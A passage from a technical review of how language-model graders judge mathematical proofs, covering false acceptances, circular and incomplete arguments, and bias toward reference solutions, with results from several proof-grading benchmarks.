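The surrounding argument may make a bad inference hard to reject. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), models wrote proofs in a simple logical notation that a program can check. They often made inferences that they rejected when shown them in isolation. The experiment tested writing proofs in formal logic, not grading proofs in prose, but the same effect in graders would explain why a prompt that separates each claim from the surrounding text helps them.

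Stronger graders can also approve false reasoning. One QEDBench problem asks for a proof of a false statement in abstract algebra. Some proof writers invented facts to prove it, such as the claim that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, when they are a textbook example of a ring that is not one. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, nearly every leading grader gave such proofs a passing score of 0.9, and GPT-5.2 Pro called the argument "mathematically sound and well-structured". Experts gave the proof containing that claim zero. An assured tone or dense notation may also help such a proof pass.

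### Supplying the missing argument

In the other case from Naik and colleagues, the proof's case analysis was incomplete. GPT-OSS-120B invented the missing central justification and accepted the proof without reporting a gap. The researchers found this failure, too, in all the models they examined.

Anyone reading a proof fills in routine steps, but a grader makes an error when it fills in a step that the writer was supposed to prove. A grader that knows more mathematics can fill more gaps, so mathematical ability alone does not prevent this error.

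Two of Naik and colleagues' prompts address graders' habit of filling gaps in a proof themselves. One tells the grader to act as someone who "pretends not to know much math" and not to fill gaps. The other uses the habit by telling the grader to try to repair the proof, and to reject it if any step needs a specific change. A grader following the second prompt on the divisibility proof could still come up with the multiple of n, but would have to treat it as a repair and fail the proof.

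These prompts came from an automated search in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly revised a set of prompts for finding the errors in 140 flawed proofs. For all but three proofs, at least one of the final twelve prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to the right error. The plain prompt had the highest false acceptance rate of the twelve.

The result overstates the model's ability, because the search used those same 140 proofs and one success in twelve attempts was enough. The errors treated as correct answers were also identified by another model, GPT-5 Mini, and the team inspected only 15 of its annotations. Even so, GPT-OSS-120B evidently can find many errors that it misses under a plain prompt.

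### Naming the flaw and passing the proof

A grader can also identify substantial flaws in a proof and still give it a passing or overly generous score. Gonzalez and colleagues report that this happened frequently in the runs they inspected, where graders could write an analysis before or after choosing a score. GPT-5 made the opposite error in the LemmaBench case, when it failed a proof over a remark it had itself described as unused.

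One example is an analysis problem that asks for a function whose p-th power has a finite integral but whose q-th power does not for any other exponent q. One submission's function failed the second condition for every q below p. GPT-5.2 Pro explained exactly why and noted that no adjustment of the construction could fix it, but still gave the proof 0.5 because it "establishes only part of the required exclusivity".

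That score is well below the pass mark of 0.9, so the example is not a false acceptance. The score may not even be very generous, because a proof with a medium-sized mistake that affects other parts of the argument gets 0.5 on QEDBench's general marking scale, and a marker could reasonably describe this submission that way.

Another problem asks for a symmetric Venn diagram made of identical convex polygons, which is impossible for six or more sets. Gemini 3.0 Pro noted that the required object cannot exist, but gave an attempted construction 0.5 for showing some understanding of the topic. A human expert was similarly lenient, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempt at the same problem 0.75 despite writing that the solution was wrong because such a construction appeared to be impossible.

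The evidence that graders pass proofs after naming a serious flaw is weaker than the evidence that they give such proofs too much partial credit, because it consists only of a general description of the logs, without a count. The order of writing also matters. In QEDBench's main experiment, the grader gave its score first, so it could not lower the score if it noticed the flaw only while writing its justification. The description of the logs does not distinguish these runs from those where the analysis came first.

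If a grader writes down a fatal flaw and still passes the proof, asking it to search harder will not help, because the problem is how it converts a list of faults into a score. Gonzalez and colleagues reach the same diagnosis, and call it a failure of calibration rather than a lack of room to reason.

### Which omissions are harmless

Telling a grader to reject every unjustified step would prevent many of these errors, but it would also fail many valid proofs. Naik and colleagues' error-finding prompts made GPT-OSS-120B reject up to 37.3% of valid proofs. Kong and colleagues describe a grader that rejected a valid proof about stability because the argument used a standard linear approximation without writing out the routine derivation.

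A sentence that is harmless in one proof can invalidate another. Suppose the divisibility problem had specified that n is a product of distinct primes, such as 6 or 30. The submitted proof would then be correct, because if several different primes each divide a number, so does their product. Few experts would object to leaving that fact unstated. When n can be any positive integer, the same closing sentence skips the hard part of the proof.

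A grader has to ask what a reader would need to add. If the missing piece is a standard fact that the reader can apply at once, the omission is usually harmless. If it is a new idea, or if the stated reason does not support the conclusion, the proof is incomplete even when the conclusion is true. Kong and colleagues instructed experts to distinguish recoverable from fatal errors in a similar way.

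Experts sometimes penalize proofs for using routine facts without justification. In a QEDBench problem about extensions of the rational numbers, several proofs used the fact that an isomorphism between two such fields leaves every rational number unchanged. The argument for this is short. The isomorphism sends 1 to 1, so it fixes every integer and then every fraction. Experts still gave a failing score of 0.75 to proofs by GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and listed the missing justification among the faults each time. On a problem this elementary, the short argument may be part of what the student is supposed to show. By the experts' standard, a grader that accepted the step without it would be falsely accepting an unjustified step.

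Some recent prompts are written to distinguish compressed steps from real gaps. In *SnapJudge* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rates the most serious problem in a proof from 0 to 10. According to the prompt, every published proof compresses some steps, and several cosmetic slips do not add up to a serious problem. The prompt reserves a score of 5 or 6 for a gap that needs a nontrivial new argument, even if the claim is probably true.

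The test proofs came from papers withdrawn from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The grader had a 0.81 probability of giving a higher severity score to a proof in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw than to one they had described as correct. Guessing would give 0.5. So the grader can usually tell which of two proofs has the worse problem, but it could still pass too many proofs if the pass mark is too lenient.

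A grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026), a project to train a small model to write proofs, sorts errors into two categories instead of using a scale. A "critical error" breaks the logical chain, while a "justification gap" is a step whose conclusion may be correct but whose argument is incomplete. When the grader finds a justification gap, it must explain the gap, assume the step's conclusion is true, and check the rest of the proof.

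Reading on in this way lets the grader find later errors, but the divisibility proof fits both categories. Its last inference is a fallacy, which makes it a critical error. Because the conclusion is true, it also looks like a justification gap. A grader that labels it a justification gap must then assume that the product is 0 modulo n, which is the theorem. Nothing is left to check, so whether the proof loses credit depends entirely on how the marking scheme treats the gap.

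### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A grader might also reject the divisibility proof for the wrong reason, for example because it doesn't define "modulo". The verdict would be correct, but a writer who fixed only that objection would leave the fallacy in place.

When Naik and colleagues used a strict step-by-step prompt, false acceptances fell close to zero for most models. The datasets did not mark where the errors were, so the researchers could not tell whether the graders were finding the real errors or just rejecting most proofs. To find out, they had GPT-5 Mini annotate the 140 flawed proofs.

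Two other models also received the twelve prompts. GPT-OSS-20B reported errors in 137 of the flawed proofs and Qwen3.5-35B in 90, and about 85% of the errors each model reported matched the annotations. Simply telling GPT-OSS-120B to presume every proof incorrect was less effective, leading it to the right error in only 108 of the 140 flawed proofs.

Kong and colleagues compared the eleven graders on VerifierBench against expert annotations. On average, the graders rejected 57.5% of the flawed proofs. When the score also depended on finding the right errors, the average fell by 12.3 points, to 45.2%.

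The share of verdicts on flawed proofs that were right for the wrong reason could be anywhere from zero to 24.6%. The 12.3-point loss doesn't determine this share, because a rejection with poorly matching reasons still kept half its credit. If poor matches caused the entire loss, they made up 24.6% of all verdicts on flawed proofs, or 43% of the correct rejections. If the loss came only from graders that found the main error but missed or added lesser ones, there were no poor matches.

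The language model gpt-oss-120b judged how well the reasons matched, and its judgments agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The matching rule was fairly strict, since the grader had to give the right reason and attach it to the right step. A grader that flagged a consequence of the error one step later could lose credit even if it had detected the underlying problem.

### Finding the faulty step

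*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, compared the two skills directly. Experts spent more than 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent competition problems. They gave no credit to a step of the form "X follows from Y" if the solution had not adequately justified Y, and they also marked any step that relied on an earlier mistake as incorrect. This is stricter than the QED-Nano prompt, which lets a grader accept later steps by assuming the earlier one holds.

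The table gives balanced accuracy on two tasks. In one, the grader judged a whole solution by labelling every step, and the solution failed if the grader marked any step incorrect. The grader could therefore correctly fail a flawed solution by objecting to a valid step. In the other, the grader had to give the number of the first faulty step or report that there was none.

| Grader | Verdict on the whole solution | First faulty step |
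|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 83.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.2% | 53.5% |

Much of Gemini's 33-point drop came from reporting errors in valid solutions, though it also misplaced real errors in flawed ones. Pandit and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the accuracies on valid and flawed solutions. For Gemini on the second task, this equals the ordinary mean, which is possible only if both accuracies were about 52.5%. So when the prompt asked for the first error, Gemini reported one in nearly half of the valid solutions.

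Weaker graders had the opposite problem and marked nearly every step correct. By the same calculation, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the incorrect ones. All these models are now old, but a grader's ability to locate errors still needs to be measured separately, because accuracy on whole proofs is a poor guide to it.

*FaithSieve* (2026), which explores whether formal verification can help locate errors, reports binary accuracy and exact accuracy separately. Binary accuracy requires only the right verdict. For a flawed proof, exact accuracy also requires identifying the first step that makes the argument mathematically unreliable.

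In a research proof, a single mistaken idea may run through several pages, so *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* compares the content of the error instead of a step number. GPT-5.5 reduces each error the referees found to one specific defect, such as a missing hypothesis or a claim that the proof uses everywhere although it holds only "almost everywhere". It then checks whether the grader reported that defect. For the divisibility argument, the grader would have to object that it ignores repeated prime factors; complaining that it is "not rigorous enough" would not count.

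## Circular arguments, omitted cases and other faults of the whole proof

Unlike the divisibility proof, some flawed proofs have no single sentence that a careful reader can point to as wrong. Each line follows from earlier lines or from a known fact, and the fault lies in how the lines fit together or in something the writer left out. Gonzalez and colleagues found that experts consistently penalised circular reasoning and other structural flaws, while model graders treated a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements". A grader that works this way doesn't track which statements depend on which, so it can miss such faults entirely. They base this finding on reading the graders' written justifications and give no count.

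### A lemma that rests on its own theorem

Imagine a problem that asks for a proof that no integer greater than 1 has two different factorisations into primes, apart from the order of the factors. A proof writer submits this:

> 1. Let a prime p divide the product ab of two positive integers, so that ab = pc for some c.
> 2. Write a, b and c as products of primes. Then ab has one factorisation made of the primes of a and b, and another made of p and the primes of c.
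> 3. A number has only one prime factorisation, so these two agree, and p is one of the primes of a or of b. Hence p divides a or b.
> 4. Now take a number with two prime factorisations, and let p be a prime in one of them. By repeated use of step 3, p divides one of the primes in the other factorisation, and therefore equals it.
> 5. Cancel p from both factorisations and repeat to show that they match factor by factor.

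Each step can pass when checked on its own. Step 3 cites one of the best-known facts in arithmetic and reaches a true conclusion (Euclid's lemma), and steps 4 and 5 are the standard textbook argument. A grader has to trace the dependencies to find the fault. Step 5 depends on step 4, which depends on step 3, which depends on the uniqueness of prime factorisation, the theorem being proved.

A sound proof of Euclid's lemma uses a different argument. If p does not divide a, there are integers x and y with px + ay = 1. Multiplying by b gives pbx + aby = b, and p divides both terms on the left, so it divides b.

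Step 3 would be acceptable in a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. Whether writers may cite a fact depends on what they are trying to prove, and a grader can't tell that from the line alone. A general rule about famous results does not help. Kong and colleagues tell proof writers they may use a result famous enough to have a Wikipedia page, and unique factorisation qualifies.

A circular argument is harder to spot when the premise is a reworded version of the conclusion, because a grader can't find it by looking for a repeated sentence. In an example from Kong and colleagues, a model had to prove that a relation was a partial order, a kind of ranking. This requires antisymmetry, which means that two different items cannot each rank below the other. The model derived antisymmetry from the absence of loops in the ranking, but in that setting the two claims were equivalent.

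A dependency graph makes the tracing systematic. Each statement is a point, and an arrow runs from each premise to each statement derived from it. In a valid proof, every statement is an axiom or follows from earlier statements, so the arrows never form a loop. *DAG-Math* (2025) explains why proof by contradiction passes this test. The conclusion P depends on a side argument that assumes "not P" and derives a contradiction, and nothing in that side argument depends on P. Induction passes too, because the case k + 1 depends on the case k, which is a different statement.

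The order of the text doesn't reliably show which steps depend on which. Park (2026) points out in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* that a calculation in an appendix may support a theorem in the main text, so a reference to a later page does not imply a circle. Conversely, the factorisation proof is circular but never refers forward, because step 3 cites a general fact instead of step 5. Even a loop in the dependency graph can be harmless if the writer has proved a lemma in two ways and only one of them uses the theorem. Park's scheme therefore records alternative proofs separately and selects one before measuring anything.

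### A case that nobody checks

The next proof is meant to show that |x + y| ≤ |x| + |y| for all real numbers x and y, where |x| is the absolute value of x.

> 1. Replacing x and y by −x and −y changes neither |x + y| nor |x| + |y|. So we may assume, without loss of generality, that x ≥ 0.
> 2. By the same replacement, we may assume that y ≥ 0.
> 3. Then x + y ≥ 0, so |x + y| = x + y = |x| + |y|, and the inequality holds.

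Step 1 is valid, and step 2 would be valid without it, but the proof can't use both because the replacement flips both signs at once. Making y positive may make x negative again.

Listing the possible signs of x and y exposes this. Leaving zero aside, there are four combinations. The proof handles two positive numbers directly and two negative numbers by flipping both signs. If one number is positive and the other negative, flipping both leaves the signs opposite, so step 3 never applies.

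The missing cases contain all the difficulty. The two sides are equal in the cases the proof covers, so the same argument would also "prove" that |x + y| always equals |x| + |y|, which is false for x = 1 and y = −1, where the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. The repair is short. If x is positive and y is negative, then |x| + |y| = x − y, and both x + y and −(x + y) are smaller than that. The remaining case follows by symmetry.

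### Other faults with no faulty line

Several other faults share this structure. The lines establish something true, but it is not the theorem.

| Fault | What the lines establish | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | The theorem, if the theorem is already known | Trace every premise back to something known independently |
| Incomplete case split | The theorem in the listed cases | List all the cases from the problem and match them to the proof |
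| Faulty "without loss of generality" | The theorem for some of the objects | Confirm that every object reduces to one the proof treats |
| Induction without a base | Each case follows from the one before | Look for the case that starts the chain |
| Proof of a weaker statement | A true result that is not enough | Compare the final claim with the problem's wording |

An induction without a base case can seem to prove an absurdity. If k = k + 1, then adding 1 to both sides gives k + 1 = k + 2. The step from one case to the next is valid, but no case is true.

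In Guo and colleagues' example of proving too little, a writer has to show that an infinite series converges but shows only that its terms tend to zero. This is not enough, because the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … tend to zero but the sum grows without limit. In a case from Kong and colleagues, a model replaced the condition |x| > M with x > M and so missed large negative values of x.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark asks models to give the line number of the first error in a formal proof. If every line is valid but the proof ends at the wrong conclusion, the expected answer is line 0.

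### How often writers commit such faults

Guo and colleagues sorted the failed proofs of ten reasoning models into eleven types, ten named ones and an "others" category. Several concern the whole proof:

- circular reasoning
- "wrong division", a case split that misses a possibility or overlaps
- "transformation error", which replaces the statement with a weaker or non-equivalent one
- "boundary neglect", which ignores endpoints and edge cases
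- "incomplete proof", such as proving that a condition is sufficient but not that it is necessary

For every model, the four most common types of failure were invalid deductions, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs. Circular reasoning and wrong divisions were relatively rare. Incomplete proofs made up a larger share of the failures on harder problems.

These proportions describe how often writers commit each fault, not how often graders miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the fault types, and the published comparison with human labels covers only the overall pass or fail. If Gemini overlooked circular arguments, the proportions would understate how common they are. Gemini also tended to call a proof incomplete when it used an unfamiliar theorem, which would inflate the count of incomplete proofs.

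### What the wrongly accepted proofs contained

Kong and colleagues' analysis of VerifierBench comes closer to measuring what graders miss. Among the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh passed, 66.1% had reasoning errors and 22.3% had structural errors. For Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the shares were 60.6% and 23.5%. Reasoning errors include circular arguments, unjustified leaps, false statements and miscalculations. Structural errors are incomplete arguments, including those that omit cases, and incorrect references to earlier steps.

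A finer breakdown gives separate figures for circular and incomplete arguments. The table shows them beside the faults in proofs that the same two models wrote for the companion test. Each percentage is a share of its column's total.

| Fault | GPT-5.5-xhigh's failed proofs (94) | Intern-S2's failed proofs (177) | Flawed proofs GPT-5.5-xhigh passed (112) | Flawed proofs Intern-S2 passed (251) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
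| Circular reasoning | 4.3% | 6.2% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Incomplete argument | 1.1% | 5.6% | 12.5% | 17.9% |
| Misread problem | 14.9% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 13.1% |

Because reasoning and structural errors together make up nearly 90% of the missed flaws, Kong and colleagues suggest that graders struggle with faults that require scrutiny of the whole argument. The finer breakdown only partly supports this. For GPT-5.5-xhigh, only 17 of the 99 proofs in these two groups were circular or incomplete. The others had leaps, miscalculations, false statements or wrong references, most of which a reader can find at a particular line. For Intern-S2, 51 of 211 were circular or incomplete.

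Adding the misread problems, where the proof answers a different question, brings the number with a fault of the whole proof to 28 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 112 false acceptances (25%) and 84 of Intern-S2's 251 (33%). The boundary between these faults and local errors is blurred, because "incomplete argument" also covers a missing derivation at a single step, and a reader can sometimes judge a leap only by checking whether another passage justifies it.

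None of these figures is a miss rate. GPT-5.5-xhigh passed three circular proofs, which could be all the circular proofs in the test or a small fraction of them. If the flawed proofs in VerifierBench had the same mix of faults as Intern-S2's own failures in the writing columns, and Intern-S2 missed every type equally often, its 251 false acceptances would include about 16 circular arguments and 14 incomplete ones. They actually include 6 and 45, which hints that Intern-S2 misses incomplete arguments more often than circular ones.

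So graders may catch circular arguments more often than most faults, and incomplete arguments less often. The latter would make sense, because an omission leaves no false sentence to object to. But the two tests contain different proofs, and the counts of circular arguments are tiny. The selection of hard cases may also have distorted the mix of faults.

### Tests with planted faults

To measure directly how often graders notice these faults, one could take valid proofs, delete a case from some, make a lemma depend on the theorem in others, and count how many the graders catch. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *PRMBench*, using GPT-4o to rewrite correct step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems so that each contained one kind of fault. GPT-4o put circular logic into 758 solutions and removed a necessary condition or premise from 756. Volunteers checked a tenth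 of the altered solutions and judged more than 92% of the changes correct.

The models then had to label each step as right or wrong. The scores below, out of 100, reflect both missed errors and false alarms, so a score of 63 does not mean that the model caught 63% of the faults.

| Planted fault | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Circular logic | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Missing condition or premise | 81.6 | 63.3 |
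| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 68.5 |
| Falsehood stated with confidence | 86.1 | 75.4 |

Humans scored only 4.4 points lower on circular logic than on confident falsehoods, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.7 points lower. This fits the idea that models have more trouble checking links between steps than checking facts. The evidence is thin, because DeepSeek-R1 was tested on a sample of 394 solutions, or about 48 for each of these faults, and the model dates from early 2025. Song and colleagues also use "circular" in a milder sense, for reasoning that loops back to an earlier step, which they class as a form of redundancy. A solution with this fault can still be correct, unlike the circular factorisation proof, which establishes nothing.

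Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, choosing each error so that the solution would lose a set number of points under the marking scheme. Planting errors lets the experimenter control where each fault is and how serious it is, which is impossible with the mistakes models make by themselves. The planted faults include imprecise notation and unjustified uses of lemmas. The study measures how closely a grader's score matches the expert's, but not which kinds of fault the grader detects. The same method would work for proofs with a case deleted.

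Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proof-checking test contains 300 formal proofs, half of them faulty. Its labels are exact because a program checks the proofs. A theorem prover produced 38 of the proofs, and random errors were then added to some of these. Language models wrote the rest, and the errors in those are the models' own. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on 97% of the proofs. Its accuracy was 94% when it also had to locate and classify the first error in each faulty proof.

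That accuracy is unlikely to carry over to prose, because formal notation lets a grader detect many faults of the whole proof by checking individual lines. Each rule may use only premises, current assumptions and formulas already derived, so a circular step breaks the rules. The rule for case analysis requires a derivation for each listed case, so the step is invalid if one is missing. In a prose proof, the grader has to keep track of the assumptions, derived results and cases itself. Even in formal notation, the strongest models struggled once proofs ran to hundreds of lines with heavily nested assumptions.

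### Whether checking line by line helps

Checking every line separately forces a lenient grader to look at leaps it might otherwise skim over, but the grader can still miss faults in the proof as a whole, or find faults that aren't there. It can pass the factorisation proof, because each line looks acceptable on its own. It can also fail a valid proof in which the support for a line comes later, as when a writer divides by x early on and deals with x = 0 in the last paragraph.

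Naik and colleagues found that, on olympiad proofs, the strict step-by-step prompt that nearly eliminated false acceptances also made graders reject many valid ones. Of the three general prompts they compared, it lowered balanced accuracy the most, by 27.3% for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. They suggest this may be because a grader reading step by step misses how the overall structure resolves an apparent local problem.

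They did not test this explanation, and there are other possible ones. The prompt was stricter as well as more fragmented, and each extra step gives the grader another chance to object. An experiment that kept the standard of rigour fixed and changed only how the grader read the proof would separate these effects.

Asking directly about the whole proof may work better. In one error-finding prompt, Naik and colleagues tell the grader to identify each claim's premises and to watch for circular reasoning and for "without loss of generality" claims that omit essential cases. In another, they list missing cases and proofs of the wrong statement among the grounds for rejection. The prompt that asks for repairs lists a missing case as a sign of an incorrect proof. With that prompt, GPT-OSS-120B reported the incomplete case analysis it had filled in itself under the plain prompt, though this single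 example doesn't show how often such questions work.

### Mapping what depends on what

A grader can also check each step separately, seeing exactly the premises that the step uses. *Graph of Verification* (2025) does this by following a dependency graph block by block instead of judging the solution as a whole. Building the graph also tests for circularity, because the steps of a circular proof cannot be ordered so that each comes after everything it uses.

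The clearest evidence that such graphs help comes from translating proofs into Lean. In *ProofFlow* (2025), a model translated written proofs step by step. It translated 53.3% of the steps without errors when it received only the earlier steps that each new step depended on, compared with 42.8% when it received all the earlier steps. Translations made with all the earlier steps were often logically inconsistent. The work also exposed flaws in some of the original proofs. *ProofFlow* did not test grading accuracy, but a grader might benefit in the same way, because it could not use an unrelated line to justify a step.

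Splitting a proof into pieces can lose the error. Two experts examined 50 proofs that *FaithSieve* had broken into small steps and judged that 43 of them preserved the first error. In another sample of 50 proofs, 25 were flawed, and the system's search for suspicious steps included the earliest error in 23 of those. The search therefore usually marked the right place for closer inspection, but this result doesn't show whether the system reached the right verdict.

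Missing arrows are a particular problem for detecting circles, because a circle shows up only if every arrow in it is present. *Explorable Proofs* (2026), a system that makes written proofs interactive, recovered 19 of the 22 arrows in one undergraduate proof. If it missed each arrow independently with probability 3/22, it would recover all three arrows in the factorisation circle only about 64% of the time.

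The system also derives its arrows from a Lean version of the proof, which may follow a different strategy from the prose. Lean would not accept a circular proof of unique factorisation, so any finished Lean version would have to use a sound argument, and the graph would show that argument instead of the writer's circular one.

Conversely, an invented dependency can make a proof look circular when it isn't. In *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had to reconstruct the dependencies in a topology proof. It found most of them, but invented several for one statement, gave another the wrong premise and failed to recover the derivation of a third.

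Even a perfect graph would not reveal an omitted case, because it contains only what the writer included. In the proof about |x + y|, the arrows run from the assumptions to the conclusion without a loop, even though the pairs with opposite signs are missing. Park proposes looking for omissions by comparing a proof with earlier ones and suggesting results that usually appear alongside those it cites, but has not yet tested the idea.

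To find a missing case, a grader has to work out the full list of cases from the problem and compare it with the proof. This is easy when the cases are four combinations of signs, but for a theorem about every finite graph, finding a complete list may be the hardest part of the problem.

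## Credit for resembling a known solution or looking rigorous

A reference solution spares the grader much of this work because it already contains the cases and steps that matter. But the grader can also give credit because a proof resembles the reference, without checking whether the proof's own steps hold. A grader without a reference can do the same with a solution memorised in training. Even with no solution to compare against, a grader may give credit for features that make a proof look rigorous, such as length, dense notation and confident wording.

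A flawed proof that follows the textbook route often uses textbook notation and a textbook tone too. An experiment has to change one of these features and hold the others fixed to show which one leads graders to give credit. Most of the evidence comes from studies with other aims.

### Flawed copies of correct solutions

*Trojan-Bench*, a set of 48 olympiad solutions from Ospanov and colleagues, is useful here because its flawed proofs began as copies of reference solutions. For each copy of a 2025 USAMO solution, the team drew a target score at random and planted errors to match it. Of the 71 errors, 27 are logical gaps and 18 are misapplied theorems. Two experts graded every solution separately and then agreed on a final score.

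One example the team wrote copies the reference solution to the problem about digits in base 2n almost word for word. It omits only the remark about the number of digits and loses one point for that.

The model graders scored the solutions once with the reference and the marking scheme and once with neither. The table gives the score bias, in points out of 7, for a single pass.

| Grader | Reference and scheme | Neither | Change due to the aids |
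|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | +2.24 | −0.92 | +3.16 |
| GPT-4o | +3.06 | +0.79 | +2.27 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.73 | −0.31 | +2.04 |
| GPT-5 | +0.98 | −0.87 | +1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.69 | −1.38 | +0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.35 | +1.46 | −0.11 |

The paper reports single-pass results with and without the aids for 13 grader configurations, and 12 of them gave higher scores with the aids. The average bias rose from about −0.3 to +1.4. One appendix describes this change as a fall, but it reverses the sign used in the paper's own definition and tables. Small differences mean little, since the paper also gives a second, different single-pass figure of −0.50 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the aids.

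Gemini 3 Pro is the exception. It was just as generous without the aids, so the supplied reference can't explain its generosity.

The aids were still useful, since the average correlation between the graders' scores and the experts' was 0.50 with them and 0.39 without. Most graders became better at telling strong solutions from weak ones, but they also scored both more generously.

The team also had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 flawed solutions and allowed it to copy or closely paraphrase the reference. Seven of the eight graders tested on these solutions gave higher scores with the aids, but GPT-5's bias rose only from +0.62 to +0.78. The target scores in this set came from the instructions to Claude, not from experts.

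### The right theorem on the wrong foundation

The sixth USAMO problem is about sharing cupcakes arranged in a circle. The reference solution uses a graph that links people to segments of the circle, then applies Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching every person with a different segment. One flawed solution linked people to single cupcakes instead, which made the theorem useless, and the experts gave it zero.

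Without the aids, GPT-5 Mini identified the faulty graph as the main fatal flaw and gave the solution an average of 0.75 points over 16 attempts. With the aids, it still gave no credit for the graph but gave partial credit for the later steps that depended on it, and the average rose to 5.62.

Kimi-K2.5's assessment of a zero-mark solution to the same problem reversed even more completely. Without the aids, it criticized the graph and gave an average mark of 0.69, but with them it described the graph as "a viable reformulation" and gave full marks in every attempt.

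Ospanov and colleagues chose these cases because the gaps were the largest, so they don't show how often this happens. The team regards it as a weakness of smaller models and argues that larger ones follow an early error through to the later steps. But Gemini 3 Pro, with the aids, also gave an average score of 5.25 to a cupcake-problem solution that was worth zero. It settled on zero when the grading procedure made it defend every possible score.

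These scores have two plausible explanations. First, a marking scheme describes the parts of a correct proof, and a damaged copy still has the right theorem in the right place, so a grader may reward the match. Second, the scheme divides the proof into items, and a grader that scores each one separately will ignore that later items depend on an earlier error. It would do so even if the proof looked nothing like the reference.

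### Separating the reference from the marking scheme

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested the two aids separately. Their dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems, with expert scores from 0 to 7. These proofs are independent attempts, unlike the solutions in Trojan-Bench. The table shows the score bias.

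| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme raised all six graders' scores, by about half a point on average. This brought o3's scores closer to the experts' but increased the average error of the other five graders, though only slightly for GPT-5. If the reference had only helped graders recognise correct steps, it should have reduced the error, so some of the extra credit may well have been for resembling the reference.

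However, adding the reference without a marking scheme lowered the scores of all six, by about 0.4 points on average. A reference can make a proof look familiar, but it can also reveal what the proof lacks, and without a scheme this second effect was apparently stronger.

### Opposite effects on copies and independent attempts

The two aids together lowered every grader's scores on ProofBench's independent attempts but raised nearly every grader's scores on Trojan-Bench's damaged copies. GPT-5's scores fell by about 0.7 points on ProofBench and rose by 1.85 points on Trojan-Bench, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.8 and rose by 2.3.

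Credit for resemblance would produce this pattern, since only the Trojan-Bench solutions are near-copies of the reference. The prompt probably doesn't explain it. When Ospanov and colleagues ran Ma and colleagues' prompt on Trojan-Bench with both aids, the biases barely changed, at +2.14 for Kimi-K2.5, +1.59 for Gemini 3 Pro and −0.81 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Ma and colleagues' prompt has no example of a finished grading, so the example in Ospanov and colleagues' usual prompt is also unlikely to have caused the generosity.

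But the two datasets differ in their problems, their errors and the quality of their proofs. Ma and colleagues found that o3 without any aids overrated weak proofs (expert scores of 0 to 2) by 1.7 points on average. It gave strong proofs (expert scores of 5 to 7) 0.8 points less than it did with the aids. The aids could therefore raise the average score on one dataset and lower it on another just because one has better proofs.

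Trojan-Bench can't settle the matter, because it has no matching set of equally flawed proofs that look different from the reference. A proper test would use pairs of proofs with the same fault and the same expert score, one following the reference and the other taking a different route. Each grader would score both proofs with and without the reference. The credit for resemblance would be

(rise in score for the similar proof) − (rise in score for the dissimilar proof).

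If the reference raised both scores by two points, the grader would have become more lenient in general, and resemblance would explain none of the increase. With GPT-5's results from the two datasets, this formula gives 1.85 − (−0.7), or about 2.6 points. This figure is a reason to run the experiment, but it isn't an estimate of what the experiment would find.

### Valid proofs that take another route

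A grader that rewards resemblance to the reference solution may also mark down a valid proof that doesn't resemble it. Marking schemes can encourage this. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes for ProofBench, and the experts who reviewed its drafts noticed that it usually divided the partial credit among the steps of the official solution. For one olympiad problem, a human-written scheme instead based partial credit on how strong a bound the contestant proved, regardless of method.

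Ma and colleagues told their experts not to treat the scheme as a rigid checklist, and their normal prompt also lets model graders credit valid alternatives. When they tried a strict prompt that penalised any deviation from the scheme, the average scores of o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

The strict prompt increased o3's average error from 0.96 to 1.10 points and reduced the two lenient graders' errors by about 0.1. But all three became worse at ranking different proofs of the same problem. The lenient graders' scores probably moved closer to the experts' only because the prompt lowered them all. The averages don't show how much of the lost credit came from valid proofs that used a different approach.

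The choice of scheme also affected the scores. o3's average error rose to 1.16 points when it used new schemes that Gemini had generated from the same prompt, instead of the ones the experts had used. The proofs and the expert scores were the same, so o3's accuracy depended partly on how the scheme happened to divide the credit.

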